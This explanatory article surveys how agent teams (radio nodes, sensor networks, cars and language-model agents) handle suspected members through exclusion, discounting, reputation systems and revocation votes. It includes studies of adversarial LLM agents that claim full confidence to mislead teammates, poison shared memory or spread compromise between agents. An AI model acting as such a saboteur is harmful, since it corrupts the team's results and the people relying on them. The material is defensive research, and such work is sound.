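# How agent teams respond to a suspected member: exclusion, discounting and reassignment

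## What a team can do after it suspects a member

Robots, radio nodes and AI programs often work in teams whose members rely on one another's messages. Robots in a fleet share a map, nodes in a wireless network pass packets to each other, and language-model agents (programs in which a model such as GPT reads, writes and uses tools) pool their answers. Any member can break down, make a mistake or fall under an attacker's control, and its teammates can rarely tell which has happened. They see a strange reading or a missing packet, and a detector or a teammate flags the member as suspect. The team usually has to act before it knows whether the suspicion is correct.

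Computer scientists have studied versions of this problem since the early 1980s, when they asked how computers could agree while some of them malfunctioned. Later work extended the question to radio and sensor networks, robot swarms, and recently teams of language models. These systems differ greatly, but the available responses are few enough to show in one small example.

### Five agents and one suspect

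Suppose five AI agents must report how many units of a spare part a warehouse holds, and each reads a different record. Agents A, B, C and D answer 40, 41, 42 and 43. Agent E reads the delivery log and answers 90, and a monitoring program flags E. The team had planned to report the average, but the average of all five answers is 51.2, which matches none of the records.

Exclusion means the other members ignore messages from E, the suspected member, and withdraw its access. The average of the four remaining answers is then 41.5. Discounting keeps E but gives its answer less weight. If E counts for a quarter of a normal member, the average is about 44.4.

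Isolation cuts E's links to teammates, tools, memory or other shared resources. The team might bar E from the notebook where all five members keep their findings, while a supervisor still reads what E produces. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the aim as keeping one agent's message a "bounded contribution" that cannot steer the others unchecked. It also warns that damage is much harder to undo once shared memory holds poisoned entries. If the team isolates E late, it still has to find what E has already written in the notebook.

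Reassignment means giving E's job to another member. B now reads the delivery log, and if B also finds 90, the team learns something about both E and the stock.

A fallback policy is a way of acting that does not depend on E. The team could work from last month's stocktake and order a few extra parts to be safe. Some teams run on such a policy from the start. *Beyond Robustness* (Prorok, Malencia and colleagues, 2021), a survey of multi-robot systems, classes these designs as "pre-operative". A system built to withstand five adversaries, for example, takes the same actions however many it faces. Such a team never has to accuse a member, but its precautions make it less efficient even when nothing is wrong.

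Real schemes often combine responses. In the protocol from *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026), each language-model agent scores its neighbours' answers, drops up to a fixed number of those that score below its own, and weights the rest by score when it revises its answer. Dropping an answer excludes that neighbour for one round, and the weighting discounts the others.

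The best response depends on why E reported 90. If E is a saboteur, keeping its report at full weight inflates the stock figure by almost ten. But the delivery log may show 50 units that arrived this morning and are not yet in the other four records. In that case 90 is right, and excluding E discards the only correct answer. A team can therefore err by keeping a saboteur or by expelling an honest member, which is called wrongful exclusion. With the same evidence, a team that expels more readily will keep fewer saboteurs but expel more honest members, so how readily it should expel depends on how much harm each error does. Discounting E's report helps little if the true figure is 90, because the resulting estimate of 44.4 is nearly as wrong as the 41.5 that exclusion gives.

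A suspected member may have made an honest mistake. Lee and colleagues distinguish faulty agents, which follow the protocol but make errors, from adversarial agents, which may do anything, and they assume that teammates cannot tell the two apart. A faulty agent may well correct itself in the next round, so a team that expels it permanently may lose a member that only needed a second try.

Suspicion can also hurt a team whose members are all honest. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) had groups of 4, 8 or 16 language-model agents try to settle on one number. A run succeeded if the agents voted to stop when they all held the same value and that value was one of their starting proposals. Every agent was honest, but some prompts warned that malicious agents might be present. With the larger of two models, Qwen3-14B, 75.4% of runs succeeded without the warning and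 59.1% with it. Both models are small and come from one family, so the size of the effect may be different for stronger models.

### Detecting, deciding and punishing

*New Strategies for Revocation in Ad-Hoc Networks* (Moore, Clulow and colleagues, 2007) splits the removal of a bad node into three steps: detecting misbehaviour, deciding whether to remove the node, and carrying out the punishment. An ad hoc network is a set of devices that organise themselves without fixed infrastructure. Here, "response" means the last two steps. Detection affects the response mainly through the quality of the evidence it provides.

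To punish an offender, every node in these networks usually deletes the cryptographic keys it shares with that offender, which can then no longer communicate with any of them. Nodes can also route messages around the offender or keep a blacklist. Deciding whether to punish a node is harder, and Moore and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty to evidence.

The best evidence against a member is a statement that anyone can check and the member cannot deny making. If a node signs two contradictory reports of its own position, any third party can verify both signatures and prove that the node misbehaved. But signatures use a lot of a small device's resources, and few kinds of misbehaviour require a node to sign evidence against itself.

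More often the evidence convinces only one party. If two nodes share a secret key, each can attach a code to its messages that proves to the other who sent them. The code proves nothing to outsiders, because the receiver holds the same key and could have made the code itself. Evidence is weaker still when the accused node can simply deny it. For example, a neighbour may claim to have overheard the node failing to pass on a packet, but packets are lost for many reasons other than malice.

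When a team acts on claims it cannot check, a malicious member can turn the team's defence against honest members by inventing negative reports about them, which is called bad-mouthing. Moore and colleagues conclude that removing a node on a single unsupported accusation would be foolish. A trusted base station does not solve the problem. If node A accuses node B of giving inconsistent locations and B denies it, the station can infer only that one of them is misbehaving.

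In language-model teams, an agent's report of its own confidence is evidence that only that agent can verify. Lee and colleagues tested a method from *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which they describe as weighting answers by self-reported confidence. Their team had four strong honest agents, two weak honest ones and one adversary that always claimed full confidence. On 30 common-sense questions, with every agent connected to every other, average accuracy fell from 69.0% before the agents exchanged answers to 14.3% afterwards. When each agent instead scored its neighbours' answers, accuracy after the exchange was 69.5%. The sample is small, but the gap between the two methods is very large.

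### Byzantine members, collusion and false identities

How much lying a team can tolerate depends on how many of its members are honest. The classic analysis, *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), describes generals around a besieged city who try to agree on a plan by messenger when some of them are traitors. The term "Byzantine" comes from this story and describes a member that may behave in any way, through fault or malice, including sending different messages to different teammates.

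Three generals cannot cope with even one traitor. Take a commander and two lieutenants.

- In one case the commander is loyal and orders both lieutenants to attack, but Lieutenant 2 is a traitor and tells Lieutenant 1 that the order was to retreat. Lieutenant 1 ought to attack, since a loyal commander said so.
- In another case the commander is the traitor. He tells Lieutenant 1 to attack and Lieutenant 2 to retreat, and Lieutenant 2 truthfully passes on what he heard.

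Lieutenant 1 receives the same messages in both cases, so he must do the same thing in both, which is to attack. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 must retreat, because he has heard "retreat" from the commander. The two loyal lieutenants therefore do opposite things in the second case. Like the base station above, Lieutenant 1 can detect that somebody is lying but cannot tell who.

Adding a fourth general lets the loyal ones agree despite one traitor. The commander sends his order to three lieutenants, each repeats it to the other two, and each then follows the majority of the three orders he has received. If one lieutenant lies, the two loyal ones still have two true copies each. If the commander lies, all three lieutenants are loyal and end up with the same three orders, so they act alike. If there is no majority, they retreat by default. The procedure stops the traitor from splitting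 the others, and it doesn't have to identify him.

Lamport and colleagues proved that a team needs at least 3*m* + 1 members to withstand *m* traitors, so more than two thirds must be loyal. The team of five warehouse agents could withstand one traitor but would need seven members to withstand two. The rule applies where a sender has complete control over what a message contains. With signatures that nobody can forge, the two-thirds condition disappears, because a commander who issues contradictory orders has signed both and the lieutenants can compare them. Better evidence can therefore let a team manage with a smaller share of loyal members. Moore and colleagues found the same for voting, where a network generally needs more than two thirds of its nodes to be good if it lacks evidence that everyone can verify, but only a bare majority if it has such evidence.

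In many teams, not every member can talk to every other, so the limit on Byzantine members has to apply to each agent's neighbours. The protocol of Lee and colleagues assumes that no reliable agent has more than *F* Byzantine neighbours, and it lets each agent discard up to *F* answers per round. An agent with only *F* neighbours could discard every answer it receives and be cut off from the team. The protocol therefore requires an (*F* + 1)-robust network, in which any two separate groups of agents include at least one agent with *F* + 1 or more links to agents outside its own group. The filtering then cannot split the team into disconnected parts, but the network needs more links, and each one brings another answer to read and score.

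All these conditions fail once enough malicious members work together. Collusion is most dangerous when the team expels members by vote. Moore and colleagues point out that attackers who exceed the voting threshold in one region can vote out every good node there. If the nodes are mobile, a few compromised ones can repeat this throughout the network.

An attacker may not need accomplices if it can pose as several members. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) gave this attack its name. If agent E can join the warehouse team four more times under new names, it holds five of the nine votes. Douceur wrote that if each faulty entity can present *g* identities, a system that tolerates a fraction φ of faulty identities tolerates only a fraction φ/*g* of faulty entities. If each attacker can pose as five members, a system that tolerates one third of its identities being faulty can therefore tolerate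 only one fifteenth of its entities being faulty.

Where new names are free, an expelled attacker can come back under another one, and the obvious checks on newcomers are weak. A team can make every newcomer solve a hard puzzle, but a machine with ten times the minimum computing power can pass as ten members. If the tests do not all run at the same time, one ordinary machine can take them one after another under as many names as it likes. Vouching does not help much either, because if three accepted members are enough to admit a newcomer, three colluding members can admit any number. Douceur concluded that without a trusted authority to certify identities, one attacker can always pose as many members, except under unrealistic assumptions.

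Researchers disagree about how far the classical limits on malicious members apply to language models. Zheng and colleagues report that on school mathematics problems their agents kept consensus with up to six malicious nodes, 85.7% of the team, although the classical limit is one-third. Their result is consistent with the theorem, which concerns guarantees against the worst possible adversary. Agents can also check a mathematics answer themselves, whereas a general in the original problem cannot deduce what order his commander gave.

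*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) takes the opposite view, that the classical guarantees do not apply to such teams at all, because the agents' outputs vary from run to run and the number of compromised agents can grow as one infects another. The variation matters mainly among the honest members. Lamport and colleagues let traitors do anything, including behave randomly, but their case for majority voting assumes that all sound processors produce the same output from the same input, and two honest language models may not. The growth in the number of traitors is a more serious objection, since a team of seven that was safe with two traitors is no longer safe with three.

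A Byzantine member can also do harm by keeping the team from reaching agreement. When Berdoz and colleagues added one to four malicious agents to eight honest ones, the group usually ran out of time without agreeing on anything, and it rarely settled on a bad value.

### What differs between settings

Some teams have a trusted centre, such as a base station or a human operator, that can certify identities, which blocks the Sybil attack, and send every member the same exclusion order. The centre often has less evidence of the misconduct than the suspect's neighbours do, so it may still depend on their reports. Some language-model systems create a partial centre by assigning one agent to inspect the others, and Jing and colleagues think the main idea is that agents should not all have equal authority. They add that a team can hardly contain a failure before tracing it to a particular agent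 and message.

How easily a team can reverse a decision matters as much. A discounted member can regain its weight, and the filter of Lee and colleagues rescores every member each round, so a mistaken rejection need not last. Deleting keys is harder to reverse. Moore and colleagues note that a network that wants to readmit nodes should blacklist them rather than delete their keys, and that every removal scheme they compare becomes more complex when removal is reversible. A team that cannot undo an exclusion has reason to demand better evidence before it acts.

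Finally, losing a member may barely affect the team or stop it altogether. Prorok and colleagues distinguish three ways in which robots work together. In coordination, robots mostly keep out of one another's way, so a warehouse fleet that loses one of ten carriers moves roughly a tenth fewer boxes. In cooperation, the task may need a minimum number of robots, for example to relay messages back to base, and losing one can leave too few. Collaboration joins robots with different abilities, and the team performs satisfactorily only when every ability is present. A search team of aerial mappers and one ground vehicle cannot replace that vehicle with another drone. Similarly, if agent B can read the delivery log, reassigning E's work takes a little time, but if only E can read it, expelling E leaves the team with no way to learn whether 90 was right.

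## Ad hoc radio networks: routing around nodes that drop packets

A phone or radio can reach only the devices within its transmission range. In an ad hoc network, devices further apart can still communicate because the devices between them relay their packets. A rescue team might set up such a network after an earthquake has destroyed the local phone masts. Each device, or node, both uses the network and relays packets for others, and relaying drains its battery.

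Several schemes for dealing with unreliable relays extend a protocol called Dynamic Source Routing. When a source S wants to reach a destination D, it broadcasts a route request. Each node that hears the request for the first time adds its address and rebroadcasts the request, so the copy that reaches D lists every node along the way. D sends this list back to S, which writes it into each packet it sends along that route. S often learns several routes and normally uses the shortest. The protocol handles broken links, but it assumes that every node on a route will forward the packets it receives.

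A node may fail to forward packets because it is overloaded, broken, selfish or malicious. Marti, Giuli and colleagues simulated networks in which 10% to 40% of the nodes misbehaved in *Mitigating Routing Misbehavior in Mobile Ad Hoc Networks* (2000), and found that average throughput (the share of sent packets that arrive) fell by 16% to 32%. Some users fared much worse than the average, since one misbehaving node on a sender's route can drop everything the sender transmits. The paper proposes a "watchdog", which detects nodes that drop packets, and a "pathrater", which steers traffic around them.

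### Overhearing the next node

Suppose packets travel from node S to node D through nodes A, B and C, in that order. A is too far from C to reach it directly, but it can receive B's transmissions. After passing a packet to B, A keeps a copy and checks whether B transmits the same packet. If B does so within a time limit, A deletes the copy. Otherwise, A adds one to B's failure count. When the count passes a threshold, A sends S a message reporting that B is misbehaving.

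This is the weak, deniable kind of evidence that Moore and colleagues describe, and it can mislead A as well as S. If another transmission collides with B's at A's receiver, A misses the packet, and B appears to have dropped it even though B forwarded it. A therefore has to count failures over a period before it accuses any node.

B can also misbehave without being detected. A can hear B send a packet but cannot tell whether C received it, so B can transmit while C is busy, or at a power that reaches A but not C. Both methods waste B's energy, so they suit a saboteur but not a node that drops packets to save its battery. B can also drop packets at a rate just below the watchdog's threshold, but it must then forward the rest. If B and C collude, C can drop every packet and B will not report it. Marti and colleagues studied only nodes that act alone, but they note that a network might have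 to forbid two untrusted nodes in a row on any route.

### Choosing a route by rating

With pathrater, each node keeps a rating for every other node it knows about, under these rules:

- A newly discovered node starts at 0.5, and each node rates itself 1.0.
- Every 200 milliseconds, the nodes on a route in active use gain 0.01 each, up to a maximum of 0.8.
- A node loses 0.05 when a link to it breaks, down to a minimum of 0.
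- A node that the watchdog has flagged gets −100.

A route's rating is the average of its nodes' ratings, and the source uses the route with the highest rating. Suppose source S can reach D either through P or through Q and R. If S knows nothing about the other nodes, the short route scores (1.0 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.67 and the long one (1.0 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.63, so S takes the short route, as it would have without pathrater.

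Now suppose Q and R have been relaying S's packets to another destination. After six seconds, their ratings reach the maximum of 0.8, and the long route scores (1.0 + 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.78. S now chooses that route, even though P has not been flagged. If the watchdog then flags P, the short route's score drops to (1.0 − 100 + 0.5) / 3 = −32.8. In a network of 50 nodes, a route containing P could not score above zero, however many good nodes it included. Small changes in rating therefore discount a node, while a rating of −100 in effect excludes it as a relay. When every known route contains a flagged node, S can broadcast a new route request to look for others.

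### What the simulations found

Marti and colleagues simulated 50 nodes travelling to random points in a square 670 metres wide at up to 20 metres per second. The nodes moved continuously in one setting and paused for 60 seconds between trips in the other. Ten connections sent data at a constant rate for 200 simulated seconds. Up to 40% of the nodes joined routes and then dropped every data packet. Each result is an average of eight runs.

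With no misbehaving nodes, about 95% of packets arrived. When 40% of nodes misbehaved and movement was moderate, the two tools increased throughput by 17%. Routing overhead, the ratio of routing to data transmissions, rose from 9% to 17%. When the nodes moved constantly, throughput increased by 27% and overhead rose from 12% to 24%. Much of that overhead came from the additional route requests. Without them, the tools still raised throughput by 16%, with 6% additional overhead. Pathrater without the watchdog made almost no difference because it had no information about which nodes were dropping packets.

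In networks where every node behaved well, the watchdog made an average of 111 false reports per run when the nodes moved constantly and 39 when they paused. Yet networks using it had about the same throughput as networks using a watchdog that made no false reports. The researchers suggest that many of the wrongly flagged nodes were poor relays anyway, because they kept moving out of range or sat in crowded areas where packets collided. False reports also prompted new route requests, which gave the senders fresher routes.

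This is reassuring about throughput, but it probably depends a good deal on false reports doing little harm under pathrater. A flagged node loses its role as a relay but can still send and receive. The simulated nodes also had many possible relays, whereas a sparse network may have no second route. Marti and colleagues recommend letting a flagged node's rating recover after a long timeout, but their runs were too short to include this.

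### Relieving or punishing the offender

Under pathrater, a node that drops packets to save its battery benefits, because its neighbours stop giving it packets to relay but still relay its own. Michiardi and Molva (2001), in *CORE*, and Buchegger and Le Boudec (2002), in *Nodes Bearing Grudges*, both raised this objection. Buchegger and Le Boudec concluded that the scheme rewards misbehaviour and so reinforces it.

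The objection applies mainly to selfish nodes, because an overloaded node needs relief and a broken one will not respond to incentives. But the simulations above fixed the share of misbehaving nodes in advance, so they could not show whether that share would grow once owners of well-behaved devices noticed that dropping packets went unpunished.

Buchegger and Le Boudec took their alternative from an example by the biologist Richard Dawkins, in which birds groom parasites off one another's heads. Some birds, the cheats, accept grooming but never return it. "Grudgers" groom any bird once but refuse those that failed to reciprocate, and in simulations they eventually drive the cheats to extinction. A node can likewise refuse to relay packets for nodes that did not relay for it. In a large network, however, each node would take a long time to identify every offender from its own experience, so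 the researchers added warnings.

The resulting protocol is CONFIDANT, short for "Cooperation Of Nodes, Fairness In Dynamic Ad-hoc NeTworks". A node that rates another's behaviour as intolerable deletes every route containing that node, ignores its route requests, stops forwarding its packets and sends an alarm. For example, suppose A is sending data to E through C and D, but D is not forwarding it. Once C has detected enough failures to pass a threshold, it sends A an alarm naming D and the offence, and A switches to a route through B. Nodes can also send alarms to a list of "friends", who can then refuse D's traffic even if they have never dealt with D. A node gives most weight to its own experience, less to what it observes happening to its neighbours, and least to reports from other nodes.

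In *Performance Analysis of the CONFIDANT Protocol* (2002), Buchegger and Le Boudec reported that a network with up to 60% misbehaving nodes worked almost as well as one with none. The misbehaving nodes only dropped packets, so the simulations did not test the effect of nodes that send false alarms.

Refusing service also creates ambiguous evidence. If B will not forward C's packets, only B knows whether it is misbehaving or punishing C for an earlier offence, as Bansal and Baker point out in *Observation-based Cooperation Enforcement in Ad hoc Networks*. Bystanders that count such refusals as offences could end up punishing the nodes that enforce the network's rules.

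### How a few liars ruin a good name

Once nodes act on warnings, a malicious node can send false ones about others, an attack called bad-mouthing. Under pathrater, A could falsely report to S that B is dropping packets. Marti and colleagues expected S to detect the lie because it would keep receiving, through A, D's acknowledgements of packets that B had supposedly dropped. This check was not tested, because the misbehaving nodes in their simulations did not make false reports. If the lie succeeded, B would lose only its relay work, whereas under CONFIDANT, nodes that accept a false alarm also refuse to carry the victim's own traffic.

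CONFIDANT requires nodes to authenticate themselves because otherwise, Buchegger and Le Boudec write, "nodes can denounce each other at will". Authentication stops a node from sending false alarms in another node's name, but not in its own. A node accepts an accusation if it comes from one fully trusted node, or from several partially trusted nodes whose trust adds up to that of one fully trusted node. If two half-trusted nodes are enough, any two that collude can get a false accusation against an honest node accepted. The rule works like a weighted vote, and some sensor networks evict nodes by formal voting.

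A simple scoring rule shows how much damage false reports can do. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, designed it for online trade, where buyers and sellers rate one another. If a node has *g* good reports and *b* bad ones, its score is

(*g* + 1) / (*g* + *b* + 2).

The score is the expected share of good conduct in future. The rule is named after the beta distribution, which describes the uncertainty about that share. With no reports, the score is 1/2, because good and bad conduct are then equally likely. Seven good reports and one bad one give 8/10, or 0.8. To combine reports from several sources, one adds up the good ones and the bad ones separately.

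Suppose node M has seen node N forward seven packets and drop one, perhaps because of a collision, so N's score is 0.8. Three lying nodes then each claim that N has dropped five packets. M now counts 7 good reports and 16 bad ones, and N's score falls to 8/25, or 0.32. If M refuses service to nodes that score below 0.5, two liars are enough to cut N off, even though M's own observations suggest that N is reliable.

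Jøsang and Ismail also describe a way to discount reports according to the reporter's own record. If M has recorded *G* good and *B* bad actions by the reporter, it counts the reporter's *b* bad reports as only

2*Gb* / ((*B* + 2)(*g* + *b* + 2) + 2*G*).

A stranger's reports have no weight because *G* is zero. If each liar has the same record with M as N does (seven good actions and one bad), its five false reports count as two.

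| Liars | N's score, reports at full weight | N's score, reports discounted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.50 |

Discounting slows the liars but doesn't stop them, and they can respond by exaggerating. Without discounting, one liar who claims 15 dropped packets does as much damage as three who claim five each. With discounting, a liar with this record adds the equivalent of at most about 4.7 bad reports, however many it invents, but three who exaggerate without limit still bring N down to about 0.33.

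A more basic weakness is that the discount depends on how well the liar forwards packets. Buchegger and Le Boudec (2004), in *A Robust Reputation System for P2P and Mobile Ad-hoc Networks*, point out that a node trying to ruin another's reputation can perform its ordinary duties well. Its good record then makes its lies more effective.

N's best protection is a long history with M. If M had recorded 70 good actions and 10 bad ones by N, the same 15 false reports would lower N's score only from 0.87 to 0.73. Bad-mouthing is therefore most effective against nodes the listener has just met, which are also the nodes about which honest reports would be most useful.

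### Relying only on first-hand observation

One defence is to ignore other nodes' reports. Bansal and Baker designed a protocol called OCEAN to find out how well a network could perform without shared reputations. Each node rates only its immediate neighbours, and only on how they handle packets it gave them. A neighbour starts at 0, gains 1 for each packet it forwards and loses 2 for each one it fails to forward. When a neighbour's rating falls below −40, the node adds it to a list of faulty neighbours.

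A new neighbour can therefore drop 20 packets in a row before the next drop puts it on the list. A neighbour that forwards two packets for every one it drops keeps a steady rating on average, so OCEAN tolerates losses of up to about a third. The node refuses all traffic from a listed neighbour, including packets the neighbour claims to be relaying, because the neighbour could otherwise pass off its own packets as someone else's.

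Nodes attach their lists of faulty nodes to the route requests they forward, to ask nodes further along to keep the listed ones off the route. A list affects only routes that run through the node that wrote it, so a malicious node gains little by listing an honest one. A malicious node can still abuse the lists by sending an altered request through the network ahead of the genuine copies, but this made little difference in simulations with randomly placed nodes.

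Because overhearing is unreliable, OCEAN gives listed nodes a second chance. If a node observes no activity from a listed neighbour for a fixed period, it takes the neighbour off the list but leaves the neighbour's rating unchanged. An honest neighbour whose radio link had failed can then restore its rating by forwarding packets, and from −42 it needs to forward 42 to return to zero. A real offender may be listed again after dropping just one more packet. OCEAN does not require anyone to hear an appeal, unlike some of the other schemes that restore accused nodes.

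Bansal and Baker compared OCEAN with a version called SEC-HAND to test what nodes lose by ignoring each other's reports. SEC-HAND works the same way except that nodes broadcast alarms, and every node that overhears one adds the accused node to its own faulty list. The simulated network had 40 nodes, 10 of which joined routes and dropped packets.

SEC-HAND did better when nodes moved fast and were slow to flag others, because a node could be warned about an offender before meeting it. When nodes were quick to flag others, OCEAN did better, because an OCEAN node's mistake affects only its own decisions, while a mistaken alarm in SEC-HAND misled every node that received it. Sharing alarms therefore did harm even when none were deliberately false. With each protocol at its own best threshold, OCEAN could outperform SEC-HAND even in fast-moving networks. Small differences between the two are not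 reliable, because results varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation larger than the mean in the most mobile networks.

Short timeouts, which gave offenders a second chance sooner, also reduced SEC-HAND's performance more than that of OCEAN, which used no alarms. A distant SEC-HAND node that had removed an offender from its list had to wait for another alarm before listing it again, while an OCEAN node could judge the offender by what happened to its own next few packets.

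Under OCEAN, each node must lose packets of its own before it recognises an offender, and an offender that moves can start afresh with every new neighbour. OCEAN also punishes offenders only weakly. In the simulations they kept a good throughput, partly because they ran OCEAN too and used it to route around one another. They did worse under SEC-HAND, where their bad reputation spread faster. OCEAN therefore protects honest nodes' traffic well but only partly resolves the objection to pathrater.

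Overhearing also misses selfish nodes that never join a route, for example because they ignore route requests. To deal with these, OCEAN has each node keep a balance of "chips" for every neighbour. A neighbour earns a chip when it accepts a packet from the node and spends one when it asks the node to forward a packet. The node refuses if the balance is too low. This can harm honest nodes at the edge of the network, which seldom get packets to relay, so Bansal and Baker gave every node a steady allowance of chips. With a low allowance, selfish nodes' throughput fell by a factor of five to six, but cooperating nodes' throughput halved.

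### Sharing only praise

CORE, Michiardi and Molva's scheme, lets nodes share good reports about each other but not bad ones. Each node rates others between −1 and +1 and refuses service to any with a negative rating. When a request succeeds, the reply lists the nodes that cooperated, and nodes that see the reply raise their ratings of those listed. Only a node's own observations can lower the ratings it gives, so a node can't damage another's reputation by lying about it.

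The drawback is that some nodes don't learn about real offenders. In one of the paper's examples, three neighbours of a misbehaving node detect its behaviour, but two nodes slightly further away never find out. If the offender moves next to them, they have to discover its behaviour by losing packets themselves.

Praise can also be false. Michiardi and Molva assume that misbehaving nodes do not collude and so have no reason to praise one another. Without that assumption, accomplices can raise an offender's beta score. An offender with one good report and seven bad ones scores 0.2, but if three accomplices each add five good reports, the score rises to 0.68. A node that knows only the shared praise also cannot tell an offender from a newcomer, because neither has received any.

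The two groups of researchers also disagree about how to weight old evidence. CORE gives older observations more weight, so that a brief lapse such as a broken link does little damage to an honest node's reputation. Buchegger and Le Boudec give recent observations more weight, because otherwise a node could build up a good reputation and then exploit it. Their system multiplies the weight of past evidence by a constant factor with each new observation. If conduct is likely to stay the same over about *m* observations, they recommend a factor of 1 − 1/*m*, which is 0.99 for *m* = 100. CORE's weighting protects honest nodes with temporary faults, but it also protects nodes that exploit a good reputation for longer. Its designers had not yet published simulations showing the size of either effect.

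### Dropping reports that differ from experience

The 2004 system of Buchegger and Le Boudec uses both good and bad reports about other nodes. Each node keeps one rating for how well another node behaves and a separate one for how truthful that node's reports are, so a node that sends false reports can't gain credibility by forwarding packets well. Nodes may pass on only what they claim to have observed themselves. A node accepts a report if it trusts the reporter or if the report is close enough to its own rating of the node described, a check called the deviation test. Accepted reports have a small weight, 0.1 in the simulations.

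In the earlier example, M's score for N was 0.8. If a liar reports no good actions and five bad ones, that gives N a score of 1/7, or 0.14. If M allows a difference of up to 0.3, it drops the report. A more careful liar might report five good actions and four bad ones, which gives a score of 0.55 and passes. M then adds a tenth of those counts to its own, and N's score falls only from 0.80 to 0.78.

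In a simulated network of 50 nodes, nodes detected misbehaving peers significantly faster when they used reports in this cautious way than when they relied on first-hand observation alone. This need not conflict with OCEAN's results, because SEC-HAND believed every alarm, while these nodes filtered reports and gave them little weight. The comparison also measured detection time, whereas Bansal and Baker measured throughput.

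The deviation test rejects some of the most valuable reports. An honest neighbour that has just watched N break down and drop five packets sends M the same report as the liar, and M rejects it for the same reason. The first witness to any misbehaviour will disagree with everyone else. Buchegger and Le Boudec therefore reduce the credibility of a node whose report fails the test but do not punish it, since punishment would discourage the warnings that the system exists to collect.

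M would accept the warning if it already trusted the witness, but a node can earn trust by telling the truth for a long time, or by repeating others' reports as its own observations, and then start to lie. The advantage does not last, because trust fades with time and recent deviations count for more, although the first few lies may get through.

A large enough group of liars can defeat the test. In *Analysis of a Reputation System for Mobile Ad-Hoc Networks with Liars*, Mundinger and Le Boudec (2006) modeled such a system mathematically and found that liars had no impact until their number exceeded a threshold. In a second analysis, they replaced a simplified one-dimensional model with the original two-dimensional system and found the same kind of sudden change between a state in which lying has no effect and one in which it does.

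## Sensor networks and vehicles: voting a node out

In the radio networks above, each node decided for itself which others to avoid, so an offender that one neighbour no longer trusted could still deal with other nodes. Such separate decisions are not enough in a wireless sensor network, where an owner scatters hundreds or thousands of cheap devices over open ground to take measurements. An attacker can pick up one of these devices, copy its cryptographic keys and use it to spy on the network or feed it false data. Every other node then has to cancel the keys it shares with the captured device, which is called revocation.

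A base station can order a revocation, but the order takes time to arrive and the station is an attractive target for attackers. *On the Distribution and Revocation of Cryptographic Keys in Sensor Networks* (Chan, Gligor and colleagues, 2005) therefore proposes that the suspect's neighbours vote on whether to revoke it.

### Voting with pieces of a secret

Before deployment, the owner gives each node a random selection of keys, each shared with one other node. Nodes that share a key with node B and have a direct radio link to it can vote against B. The owner also creates a secret that authorises B's removal and gives each potential voter one piece. A node votes by revealing its piece, and enough pieces together reveal the secret.

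The pieces are points on a curve. Suppose three votes are enough to remove B, and the secret is the curve *y* = 5 + 2*x* + *x*². Three voters hold the points (1, 8), (2, 13) and (3, 20). Only one curve of this kind passes through all three points, so the three voters together can recover the numbers 5, 2 and 1. Two voters cannot, because infinitely many such curves pass through any two of the points. Real secrets use very large random numbers.

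A vote proceeds as follows:

1. When node A first connects to B, B gives A a code that unlocks A's vote against B. If B refuses, A drops the link.
2. When A detects that B is misbehaving, it broadcasts its point around B's neighbourhood, with a few extra values that prove the point is genuine.
3. The first vote opens a session. Each voter starts a timer and records the valid votes it receives until the time is up.
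4. A voter that then has three votes works out the curve and broadcasts a hash of it to the whole network. A hash is a short fingerprint that nobody can produce without knowing the curve.
5. Each node that shares a key with B checks the hash against a value in its memory and deletes the key.
6. If there were too few votes, the voters discard them and tell the base station. The next session uses a new secret, so the old points are worthless.

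The sessions correct a flaw in an earlier version of the scheme, in which votes never expired. In an example from Chan and colleagues, each honest node casts one mistaken vote a month and three votes remove a node, so the average honest node would last less than three months. With sessions, three mistaken votes remove an honest node only if they come at nearly the same time, so nodes can vote on weaker suspicion and react faster.

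Two neighbours might vote too close to the end of a session to receive each other's votes, and each would then count one vote too few. Each node that detects misbehaviour therefore votes in the current session and again in the next.

The owner must also load every session's secrets in advance. With six sessions per node, a network of 10,000 nodes needs 60,000 curves. An attacker could try to use up the sessions for voting against B by calling votes that fail. B's neighbours would then stop communicating with B until the base station sent more sessions. Voters therefore report any node that repeatedly calls failed votes, and the base station can remove it. Nodes can thus vote to remove a member without a central authority, but they still need one for maintenance.

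### What the vote guarantees

Chan and colleagues proved that if the threshold is *t* votes, the network always removes a captured node that *t* honest neighbours have detected, and never removes a node on fewer than *t* votes. They could not prove that every removed node was captured, because *t* captured nodes can vote against an honest one, and the other nodes cannot distinguish those votes from *t* honest votes against a captured node.

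The unlocking codes limit how many nodes an attacker can remove. Suppose an attacker has captured six nodes, each carrying votes against 200 others. If all 1,200 votes worked, the attacker could remove 400 nodes at three votes each. But each captured node gets codes only from its direct neighbours. If each has 20 neighbours, the six nodes have 120 usable votes and can remove at most 40 nodes. In general, if removing a node takes *t* votes, *c* captured nodes with at most *d* neighbours each can remove no more than *cd*/*t* others.

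This limit depends on each node staying in one place under one identity, which the protocol relies on other mechanisms to enforce. In a separate paper, Moore showed that the underlying method of distributing keys let colluding nodes reuse some of their keys to create many false identities.

Removal can also be incomplete. Two nodes without a preloaded key can set one up later through the nodes between them. Moore and colleagues point out that a node that made such a key with B is not one of B's voters and has no stored value for checking the removal order, so it keeps the key and B can still communicate with it. The owner can fix this by loading the checking values onto every node, but this takes more memory.

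### Cars that ignore a neighbour until the authority acts

Cars can warn one another by radio of accidents and sudden braking. Unlike sensor nodes, they have a central authority, because every car has to be registered. A certification authority issues each car a certificate, and the car signs its messages with the matching key. But the authority may take a long time to gather evidence and revoke a certificate, particularly where there are few roadside stations to carry messages. Meanwhile, a car with a valid certificate can report that an accident is further away than it is, so that drivers brake too late.

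Raya, Papadimitratos and colleagues (2007), in *Eviction of Misbehaving and Faulty Nodes in Vehicular Networks*, designed a protocol called LEAVE to cover this interval. A car that detects misbehaviour broadcasts a signed accusation to all cars in range. Each car adds up the accusations it receives. Once they pass a threshold, it ignores the suspect and broadcasts a "disregard" message containing several accusers' signatures. When it can next reach the authority, it reports the suspect, because only the authority may revoke a certificate.

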